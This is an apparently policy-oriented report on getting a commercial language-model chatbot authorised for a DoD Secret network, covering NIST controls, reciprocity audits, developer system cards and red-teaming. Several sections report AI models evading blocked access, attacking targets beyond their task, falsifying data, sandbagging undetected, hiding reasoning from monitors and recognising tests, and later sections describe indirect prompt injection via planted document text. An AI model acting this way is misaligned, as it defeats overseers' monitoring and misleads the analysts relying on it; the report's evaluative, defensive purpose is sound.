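Suppose a cloud provider adds a commercial language model to a region that DoD has already authorised for Secret data, and the headquarters builds its chatbot on this service. The table lists one control from each of six families in NIST's catalogue. The split is illustrative, because the real one depends on the provider's contract and where the official draws the authorisation boundary.

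| Control | Status | What the assessor does | Evidence about the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access control (PE-3) | Inherited | Relies on the region's earlier assessment of its guards and locks | None |
| Incident response policy (IR-1) | Inherited | Relies on DoD policy | None |
| Event logging (AU-2) | Shared | Relies on the cloud's logs of connections, but checks that the model service logs its own use | The log may hold answers, but nobody has marked them right or wrong |
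| Information in shared resources (SC-4) | Shared | Relies on the cloud to keep customers apart, but checks that the model service keeps users' sessions apart | Whether one user's text turns up in another's answer |
| Configuration change control (CM-3) | New | Checks who may replace the model's weights and who approves the change | None |
| Information output filtering (SI-15) | New | Feeds a filter unsuitable output and sees whether it blocks it | Whether answers have the expected form, but not whether they are true |

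Installing a language model on a server doesn't change how well the guards protect it, so repeating that assessment would be a waste. Four of the six controls need some new assessment, and for three of those the assessor will see the model's answers. For example, the assessor could check the logging by asking the chatbot a question and looking for the entry in the log, which would work even if the answer were false.

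Output filtering is the control closest to what the analysts care about. NIST intended it for attacks that make a program return material it should not, such as a database dump, and does not include it in its standard control sets. A filter could stop an answer marked Top Secret, but it would let through the false statement that the convoy had crossed the bridge, because a wrong summary has the same form as a right one.

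None of the six controls would therefore produce an error rate for the summaries. The headquarters could use the control on developer testing to order trials of planted instructions, but those would provide evidence only of how the model behaves under attack.

An inherited control may also no longer be sufficient once the model is added, because the region's assessors examined the staff and equipment there at the time. If the model service brings in new servers, or engineers from the AI company who need administrative access, somebody has to check that the old assessment still covers them.

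### Why officials decline reciprocity

If one headquarters has assessed a chatbot and a second wants to use it, the second's authorising official could accept that assessment instead of ordering another. This is called reciprocity, and leaders of the Department of Defense have pressed for it for a decade. In 2016 the department's chief information officer complained that offices were repeating tests unnecessarily. In *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), the Deputy Secretary of Defense was still asking for a more collaborative culture.

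DoD OIG's 2021 audit examined four organisations. US Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency practised reciprocity, but the Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Human Resources Activity did so inconsistently. Officials at the logistics agency believed their missions were unique, and had unticked the box that shares a system's documents across the department. The human resources agency was reorganising and had not made anyone responsible for reciprocity. Both agencies corrected these faults during the audit.

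Four organisations are too few to show how common the problem was, but the auditors also found seven parts of the department that had not marked authorised systems for sharing. The chief information officer's staff had not been checking whether they did. According to Porchia and Finkenstadt, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2023 that DoD had only partly carried out a recommendation to create a reciprocity process.

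Carroll attributes the reluctance partly to practical obstacles. An official cannot search other organisations' repositories, and the official who signed the original authorisation must approve access to the package by hand. The package may also use a different format and cover different controls. Some programme offices give up and build a new package, copying in the old documents one by one.

Officials also have little to gain from accepting a colleague's assessment. They will answer for any breach and get no credit for the months saved. Carroll notes that no mechanism holds an authorising official accountable for the consequences of a delay.

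Reciprocity is also harder for classified systems, because DoD lets organisations leave them out of the sharing database. The second headquarters may therefore never learn that a package for a Secret chatbot exists. The exemption is understandable, since a list of unfixed weaknesses in a Secret system would be very useful to an intruder, but it means reciprocity is probably weakest on the networks where this chatbot would run.

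A second headquarters can be right to refuse an inherited authorisation, because an authorisation covers the people and procedures around a system as well as the software. Suppose analysts at the first headquarters check every summary against the original report, while staff at the second read the summaries aloud in a targeting meeting. The first headquarters' authorisation package is then good evidence about the locks and logs but poor evidence about the risk at the second.

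### Officials who did not read the evidence

Auditors have also found officials relying too readily on other people's evidence. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) covered commercial clouds, the platforms from which a model service would inherit most of its controls. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023), the auditors chose five systems from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. These ran on three commercial cloud services, all of which held the necessary authorisations at the right impact level.

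The officials had relied on those authorisations without reviewing the supporting documents or the later monitoring reports, according to passages of the audit that The Stack quotes. This mattered because the three services had "significant unmitigated vulnerabilities" between them, though the public version of the audit omits how many.

The auditors did not choose the five systems at random, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many other officials behave this way. It shows that a system can hold a valid authorisation at the right level despite known and serious weaknesses. The auditors recommended that the Air Force reconsider two of the authorisations, and the federal website Oversight.gov still lists DoD OIG's recommendation as open.

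Other audits found related problems:

- Navy auditors found that the Navy and Marine Corps had accepted four systems through reciprocity without a written agreement about who would maintain and monitor their security.
- Air Force auditors reported in 2017 that 21 per cent of the service's financial systems were running without a current ATO. On average these systems had been on the network for more than 110 days.
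- At the Department of Energy, auditors found cloud systems that could have carried risks of which the authorising official was unaware and which the official had not accepted, as MeriTalk reports.

These findings show that officials were carrying risks they had not examined, but not how often intruders exploited them. For the headquarters' chatbot, this means reading the cloud region's list of unfixed weaknesses before inheriting anything from it. A flaw in the software that separates customers could expose the analysts' questions, even if the assessor had examined the model service carefully.

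### How long authorisation takes

The usual complaint is that this evidence takes too long to assemble and is mostly paperwork. Hannah Hunt, who has been through the process with several of the military services, makes this case in *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken* (2025), writing that military users often wait months or even years for software.

Good measurements are scarce. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for data on how long authorisations take and found no benchmarks, either for the whole process or for any single stage. The figures that exist come from people who have been through it:

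| Source | Basis | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force personnel in autumn 2024, and published literature | 6 to 18 months expected, with some cases reaching 24 |
| Carroll | One cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 of its own projects | Up to 36 months |
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | Published accounts of the Air Force's "Fast Track" process | As little as 5 weeks |

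These figures are estimates and selected cases, and they may not all measure from the same starting point. A programme manager may count from the award of the contract, while an authorising official may count from the arrival of a complete package. Carroll also warns that claims of an "ATO in a day" come from programmes that had already built automated checks and a working relationship with their official. Even six months is far longer than DoD's current goal of deploying new AI models within 30 days of public release.

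Much of the delay produces no evidence. According to Carroll, programmes seeking a first authorisation spend much of their time finding an official with the right authority and learning which forms that official wants. More than half of the 20 projects in the survey lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. DoD could remove these delays without weakening any assessment.

The argument against shortcuts is that they move risk to other users of the network. A headquarters benefits from getting its chatbot a few months early, but if an intruder uses the chatbot to reach a logistics system on the same network, that system's owners suffer the harm without having been consulted. The 2023 cloud audit gives this argument some support because people whose data was stored on those services were exposed to weaknesses that their own officials had not examined.

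Delay also shifts risk, because an old system with known faults stays in use while its replacement waits for approval. There is therefore a strong argument against skipping the list of known vulnerabilities, but a weak one against reusing a document instead of retyping it for a second official.

### The Accelerated Mission Software instruction

The Department of War's instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), is meant to speed up the process by changing the form of the evidence. It took effect on 8 September 2026 and applies to nearly all the department's software, including commercial products and national security systems, but exempts early research and prototypes.

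The instruction requires machine-readable evidence for all software that runs on the department's networks. The evidence must include a list of the software's components, called a software bill of materials, and show whether the build process was sound and how secure the application is. Assessors must take this evidence into account when they assess controls, so the instruction changes what goes into a package. The chief information officer has yet to define the exact formats on an official website.

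A bill of materials would list the code libraries that the model service uses, and a build record could help to show that nobody had altered the software on its way into the Secret region. Both would be useful to an assessor, but they would not show whether the model summarises reports correctly, because its behaviour comes from training.

The rule on reciprocity is firmer than DoD's earlier appeals. Software platforms must share standard evidence such as security scans and build records, and authorising officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". That should make it harder to refuse a package because of its format, but it could also encourage officials to accept evidence without studying it, a habit the inspector general criticised in 2023. The instruction partly guards against this, because the shared evidence must identify remaining weaknesses and development teams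 must still arrange periodic, independent government tests of cyber security to check the automated results.

One clause would fill the gap left by the six controls. It says that for each "AI-enabled capability", the part of DoD that uses it must assess the risks of that particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them. For the headquarters' chatbot, a suitable benchmark might be the proportion of summaries that contain a factual error.

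It is unclear whether the clause covers the chatbot. It appears under the heading "AI in Software Development", in a part of the instruction written for teams that use AI to help build software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the instruction the same way. A programme office that did not want to benchmark the chatbot could therefore argue that the clause applies to an assistant that writes code but not to one that summarises intelligence. However, the phrase "each AI-enabled capability" is broader, and an official who wanted benchmarks for the chatbot could reasonably cite it.

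A neighbouring clause is narrower, requiring a record only of the models, versions and significant datasets that a team used to generate or test software. The instruction as a whole covers DoD's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, but not those outside DoD, such as the CIA. It does not change the Director of National Intelligence's policies on protecting intelligence systems, so an agency inside DoD may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

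Even where the benchmark clause applies, it does not specify who runs the tests. A programme office could offer the developer's published scores, but it would have to show that the tests behind them resembled its own analysts' work.

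## Developers' evaluations and system cards

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In these cards, the companies explained why they thought their models were fit for public release. An official deciding whether to use either model for the headquarters' chatbot would be reading the card for a different purpose, so the details of the tests matter more than the headline results.

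### What Anthropic tested

The first evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for judging when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It also found that the model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. Other tests cover attacks on computer systems, harmful requests, users' wellbeing, political bias, and the model's conduct as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools.

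Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its public service. Under those conditions, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than the other models compared. For a test of covert influence campaigns, the company used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training.

The broadest test of the model's conduct is an automated behavioural audit, which used roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score of any model so far on this audit. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in a separate evaluation, the model tried to get round its assigned limits about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5. That is a large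 improvement, but an official would also need to know how often it still tried.

Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, had access over ten business days and set the model five tasks. It examined only whether Opus 5.5 would now greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own policy, or to judge the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend). METR worked unpaid and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

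### What OpenAI tested

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions, medical questions, factual errors and obedience to restrictions.

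OpenAI ran most of these tests without the safeguards it uses in its public service. The jailbreak tests, for example, leave out the classifiers, separate programs that screen for harmful use. The results are useful to an official because a copy of the model on an isolated network may also lack those classifiers.

Three outside groups also tested Astra: Gray Swan, which makes automated tools for attacking AI systems; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Test conditions varied a good deal, as these examples from both cards show.

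| Test | Version and conditions | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra: jailbreaks | Model without production safeguards | OpenAI |
| Astra: planted instructions | Version with safeguards enabled | Gray Swan |
| Astra: office tasks | With and without a policy on when to ask the user's permission | OpenAI |
| Astra: deception and sabotage | Near-final version, tested over three days | Apollo Research |
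| Astra: attacks outside the assigned task | Simulation with no real network | UK AISI |
| Opus 5.5: conduct as an agent | Model without extra production safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5: covert influence campaigns | Variant with reduced safety training | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5: AI research | Access over ten business days | METR |

Some outside evaluators' results were unfavorable. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they included an explicit ban. OpenAI published these figures in its system card, which is some evidence that it does not publish only favorable results.

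OpenAI has revised the card since release. On 22 September it corrected Astra's medical scores because it had misconfigured the earlier test, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests. An official who puts a system card in an authorisation package should therefore record which version they used.

### A system card against an official's needs

To approve the chatbot, the authorising official would want evidence on six matters. The table compares them with the Astra card.

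| What the official needs | Relevant part of the Astra card | Need met? |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling: who can read the analysts' questions, and how long the service keeps them | OpenAI filters training data to reduce personal information, but handling on a Secret network depends on whoever runs the service there | Not met |
| Resistance to hostile input | Tests of jailbreaks and planted instructions, including Gray Swan's | Partly met: the attacks are relevant, but nobody aimed them at the headquarters' search tool |
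| Accuracy on mission tasks | Medical questions, and ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported errors | Not met: a public test cannot use Secret reports |
| Behaviour with tools | Simulated office work, coding tasks and attempts to get round restrictions | Partly met: the headquarters will have other tools and permissions |
| Provenance: where the model came from, and whether the delivered copy is the tested one | A general statement that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them | Not met |
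| Known limits | Remaining failures, recognition of tests, and weaker monitoring | Met for the public version |

OpenAI tested Astra for factual errors using conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. It removed identifying details and checked whether Astra repeated that mistake or made any other. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they were difficult, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. An official could reasonably prefer Astra to Sol on this evidence, but could not estimate from it how many summaries would be wrong. The headquarters could usefully copy the design by collecting reports that analysts have misread or disputed and testing the model on those.

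OpenAI tested its models' use of tools in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4 per cent of cases, against 18.8 per cent for Sol. With a policy telling the model when to ask permission, the rates fell to 3.0 and 8.0 per cent. Astra's rate of data leaks, the outcome that matters most on a Secret network, was almost the same without the policy (4.3 per cent) as with it (4.5 per cent). The cases were deliberately hard, so these rates don't predict how often the chatbot would leak a report. They are still a reason for the headquarters to let the chatbot search the archive but not send messages.

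Opus 5.5 would get the same marks as Astra in four of the rows. Anthropic's tests of planted instructions and agent behaviour are relevant to the chatbot but do not reproduce its conditions. No public system card can describe data handling on a particular Secret network or report accuracy on secret documents.

### Evidence that only the developer can produce

A developer can track how its model changes during training, but outsiders normally see only the finished version. OpenAI measured how well Astra could control its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitoring programs check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which a model with such control may be able to hide. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. An outside assessor could have measured this ability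 in the finished model but not seen when it appeared.

The developer also knows what the model was trained on. OpenAI built two of its tests of restrictions after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. An outside tester would have to rely on OpenAI's account of when the tests were built.

Many developer tests would be expensive to repeat. In one, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, reconstructed the files and conversation for each, and had Sol and Astra each continue from the same point. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. The tasks belong to OpenAI, so no headquarters could repeat this test, and it would be wasteful to discard the evidence simply because OpenAI produced it.

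There are also signs that companies act on bad results. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had earlier paused a large training run, which it says it restarted on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. Such delays are costly, so the tests are evidently more than publicity.

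A cancelled release is good evidence that the company will stop when results are bad enough by its own standard, but weaker evidence about the models it does release. OpenAI decided that Astra's remaining failures were acceptable for paying customers, but an authorising official might not accept them on a Secret network.

### The developer's interest in the result

The developer chooses which tests to run, what to compare the model with and how to describe the results. Most of the comparisons in the Astra card are with OpenAI's own earlier models. In one test, a simulated workplace blocked the model with a warning such as "access denied", and OpenAI counted how often the model looked for a way around the block. Sol did so in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra's lower rate would please a customer choosing between the two, but an official might think 19 per cent was far too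 high. OpenAI points out that most of the situations were low-stakes and that production safeguards would probably stop many of the attempts. This is a fair defence of the public service, but the headquarters may not have those safeguards.

OpenAI also uses its own models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol assessed how realistic the replayed coding tasks were, and GPT-5.4 Thinking searched Astra's reasoning for signs that it was tailoring its behavior to the test. There is too much text for people to read it all, but models from one company may miss the same problems, so an independent assessor should have people, or another company's model, rescore a sample.

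Some of developers' decisions about their models rest more on judgement than on scores. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the tests to distinguish between models. The review also questions Anthropic's decision to place Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, below a biological-risk threshold. Anthropic pointed to habits such as the model's unproductive checking of its own work, but thezvi replies that a skilled user could correct for them. Anthropic may be right about Opus 5, but an official who accepts such a decision is relying on the company's opinion as well as its data.

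These system cards address the risks of public release, as they would even if the companies had no stake in the results. OpenAI tests how Astra handles teenagers and self-harm, which is of very little use to the headquarters. Other results may mislead it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. Helping a stranger follow someone is a serious failure in a public product, but an agency that lawfully tracks foreign officers might want that help and consider a refusal the failure. OpenAI does measure whether Astra refuses legitimate requests, but it judges legitimacy by its policies for the public.

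### How the method changes the score

In the Astra card, a change in scoring method reverses a ranking. HealthBench is a public test of answers to medical questions, and long answers can score higher because they have more chances to meet the grader's criteria. Without a correction for length, the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9. With OpenAI's correction, Astra led 58.3 to 56.5. The correction is reasonable and OpenAI gives both sets of figures, but an official who saw only one set would misjudge how firm the result is.

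Cheating poses a harder problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and handled cheating, and METR ended up with three different time horizons.

A model's success rate can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, passes 20 by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and fails 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent if the tester discards those 20 tasks. Each rule has a reasonable use. For a chatbot that summarises reports for analysts, counting cheating as failure seems right, because an analyst gains nothing from a summary that passes the scoring program but isn't faithful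 to the report.

The test itself may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that AI companies used for years to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole set, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The flawed checks lowered models' scores and the earlier exposure raised them, so nobody could recover a true score by adjusting the published one.

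A developer found these faults, which is evidence of developers' expertise. But companies had already been advertising their scores on the benchmark. An official who receives a score therefore has good reason to want it verified as SA-11(3) describes.

### Government variants

A government variant is a commercial model tuned, configured or hosted differently for government users. It might refuse fewer requests about weapons or classified documents, or run without the public service's classifiers. The public system card then describes a related product, and the official has to find out how much the two differ.

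Anthropic sells one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for them. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cyber security. Test results for the underlying model might apply to both versions, but a result that depended on those extra safeguards would apply only to Fable.

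Safeguards can also change which model replies. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's public service passes most cyber security tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. If the headquarters installed only Opus 5.5, those tasks would either go to Opus 5.5 or fail. The official would have to ask which would happen and find test results for that arrangement.

The same problem affects OpenAI's protection against cyber misuse. OpenAI describes this protection as layers, consisting of refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of abuse. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain when the model is moved to an isolated network. Someone would have to install the classifiers there separately. Later detection depends on people who can see what users are doing, and the headquarters is unlikely to let OpenAI's staff read its analysts'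 questions.

OpenAI has also added a system that monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this system uses a lot of computing power. On a Secret network, the headquarters or its cloud provider would have to run the monitor, pay for it and respond to its alerts. The monitor would also need authorisation. Without it, the official would lose a protection that OpenAI considered worth the computing power.

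The effects of tuning are harder to predict. Training a model to refuse less when it reads about weapons may or may not also make it more likely to obey an instruction planted in a report, and only testing the variant can show which. The developer is well placed to do this because it has the original tests and both versions of the model. The official could ask for a list of every difference from the public model and the results of rerunning the relevant tests on the variant. The public system card is not a substitute for these, but a government customer may be able to get them in confidence.

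### Models that recognise tests

A developer's test is informative only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside the test. There is now considerable evidence that models can sometimes tell whether they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work.

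Apollo Research found much higher rates in its tests of deception, where Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Astra rarely misbehaved. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because its awareness of being evaluated was so high and the time for testing so short.

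A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, just as an analyst can realise that a question is a training exercise and answer it as usual. OpenAI checked whether awareness of testing explained Astra's better record in the replayed tasks by removing the cases in which either model had written about a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, which makes it less likely that awareness produced the whole improvement.

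The check can remove only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of about a thousand tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. OpenAI also found that, when told to, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. This shows an ability rather than a tendency, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. Still, if a model's chain of thought doesn't mention being tested, that is now weaker evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

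UK AISI's hacking simulations show how hard it is to interpret such behaviour. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. Its attacks on outside targets would be less alarming if it made them only because it knew the targets were fake. But UK AISI notes that in real incidents, models from other companies wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking forbidden actions.

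Whether the chatbot can recognize a test matters more for some risks than for others. A model that misreads a sentence about a convoy will probably misread it in a test too. Recognition is more worrying where the model uses tools and might keep to its limits only when it detects a test. The headquarters could reduce the problem by testing the chatbot on real reports, through the same screens that analysts use, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

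### Khlaaf's argument from defence standards

Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and her co-author Sarah Myers West raise a more basic objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), arguing that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. Societies settled over decades how much risk they would accept from nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and engineers must show that safety-critical and defence systems meet such limits. Nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the companies have set their own, appealing to an arms race and to speculative catastrophes, and that the result is a lower standard for military AI. They want the models to undergo the same kind of assurance as any other defence system.

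Conventional safety engineering starts from how a system will be used. If staff read a chatbot's summaries aloud in a targeting meeting, an engineer would ask what happens when a summary wrongly places a convoy on the far side of a bridge. The engineer would then set a tolerable rate for that error and gather enough evidence to show that the system stays below it. A system card instead describes what the model can do and how often it misbehaves in chosen tests. An accrediting official cannot judge from those results whether the system is safe enough without knowing how it will be used.

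OpenAI concedes part of this. After Astra did not attack a planted decoy in one set of tests, the company warned that a zero rate "does not establish" that the model would respect every boundary in the real world. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic similarly admitted that current evaluations cannot find every failure before release. Assurance in Khlaaf's sense requires a positive case that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose, and the companies do not claim to have made one for military use.

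A company could reply that it sells a general-purpose model, and that a customer who chooses to use it in targeting should make the safety case. That division of labour is reasonable, but it supports Khlaaf's conclusion about system cards, because it means the cards cannot replace the customer's own assurance.

Another possible reply is that the old standards don't fit, because they presuppose a specification and nobody can specify the right answer to every question someone might ask a language model. This is less true of the headquarters' chatbot, which has one task and a known group of users, and for which somebody could set a tolerable error rate. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection also has less force where little depends on the answer. If an analyst uses the chatbot only to find reports and then reads them in full, it would be excessive to demand the level of assurance expected of a weapon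 system. Their objection is most persuasive for uses in which people act on the output before anyone has checked it.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators are an obvious way to reduce reliance on companies' tests of their own models, but their independence currently varies. Anthropic could edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, and METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff because it drew on sensitive information. METR approved the final wording of the Opus 5.5 summary, so there is no reason to think it is false, but readers cannot tell what an unedited version would have contained.

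Developers can show outside reviewers material that they withhold from the public. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR published its own opinion of the report's argument (METR, 2026). This resembles verification under SA-11(3), but an agency using this approach for a classified system would need evaluators with security clearances.

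In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and would not be limited to the three days Apollo had. They could also check that the delivered version was the tested one, which would help with provenance. But they would depend on the company for access, and might hesitate to publish something that would end it. The commitment would be much more useful to an authorising official if the evaluators could send their findings to the government without the company's approval.

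On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal means of enforcement, and the Associated Press calls the arrangement self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An audit of internal controls could establish that a company ran the tests it said it ran, kept the records and reported the failures. This would make a system card more credible, but it would not produce an error rate for intelligence summaries.

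An audit required by statute could go further. The law could compel access, stop the company from choosing a friendly auditor or editing the report, and punish false statements. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card only three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so an annual audit would reach many models after customers had started using them. It would therefore be better suited to checking a company's testing process than to checking individual models. A legislature would probably write the law with the public in mind, and an auditor without a clearance could not examine a classified government variant.

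Even without such a law, DoD could require as a condition of purchase that an evaluator it accepts test the government variant, and that the authorising official receive the findings before the company can edit them. The company could still correct factual mistakes in a separate reply. The official would then have evidence about the model that analysts would actually use, from people who did not build it.

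## Red-team results

Anyone who tests a government variant of a model will probably spend some of the time attacking it and call the results a red-team report. Security specialists and AI companies both use that term, but for different work. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon approved OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work after "months of security testing". The testers may have tried to break into servers, to make the model misbehave, or both. An official who hears that a model has been red-teamed has to find out which kind of testing was done.

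### Attacking a system and attacking a model

Control CA-8 in NIST's catalogue covers penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* explains that this goes further than automated scanning. A scanner might find that the chatbot's server runs an outdated program, while a penetration tester would try to use that program to reach the archive. Rules of engagement, agreed in advance, set out what the testers may attack and how they must protect any secrets they find.

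Enhancement CA-8(2) adds red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a real adversary and may try to deceive staff by phone or email as well as attack the software. *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, a copy of NIST's discussion, contrasts these exercises with penetration tests, which may be done mainly in a laboratory.

AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean attempts to make a model misbehave, for example by getting it to give dangerous advice or obey an instruction hidden in a document. An attacker can do this without finding any flaw in the server, and an intruder can steal archived data without typing a prompt. A good red-teaming result is therefore very weak evidence that a server security test would go well, and vice versa.

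The rules on who may do the testing also differ. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, enhancement CA-8(1) requires penetration testers to be independent in much the same sense as assessors under CA-2(1). A government team or an outside firm could qualify, but the AI company could not test its own model service, and the headquarters' contractor could not test the application it had built. NIST includes CA-8(1) in its standard set for high-impact systems. No equivalent rule covers attacks on a model's behaviour, so a developer can use its own staff, hire a firm such as Gray Swan, or invite a government institute to do them.

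An official could combine the two activities through CA-8(2), which leaves a blank for the agency to name the exercises it wants (SPARTA, *CA-8(2)*). The headquarters could specify an exercise in which testers plant instructions in documents that the chatbot will retrieve. The results would then be evidence for a security control, and an official who had also selected CA-8(1) would have good reason to keep the developer's staff off the team.

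### Hostile documents on an isolated network

Prompt injection can be direct, when the person typing is the attacker, or indirect, when the hostile text is in something the model reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that language models are vulnerable because they generally receive their developer's trusted instructions and outside material in a single stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

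Indirect attacks also seem to work more often than direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks and 5.7 per cent for direct ones in a 2025 competition, where almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models.

Disconnecting a network from the internet keeps out most people who might type a hostile prompt, but hostile documents can still get in. An intelligence archive is full of text that foreigners wrote, such as captured papers and intercepted messages. An adversary who expects an agency to collect a document can include text meant for the chatbot that will process it. The adversary gets no reply and cannot have stolen files sent out over the internet, but the text might still cause the chatbot to leave a report out of a summary or change the report's description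 of a convoy.

### The competition of 2026

The most useful public evidence on this threat comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with help from AI companies, CAISI and UK AISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an AI agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Each scenario had a harmless task, one place where the participant could insert text, and a harmful action for the agent to take. In one, a user asked for urgent emails and the participant tried to make the assistant hide a message about a contract deadline. An analyst whose chatbot hid a report in this way would have no reason to look for it.

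In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent of attempts, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent.

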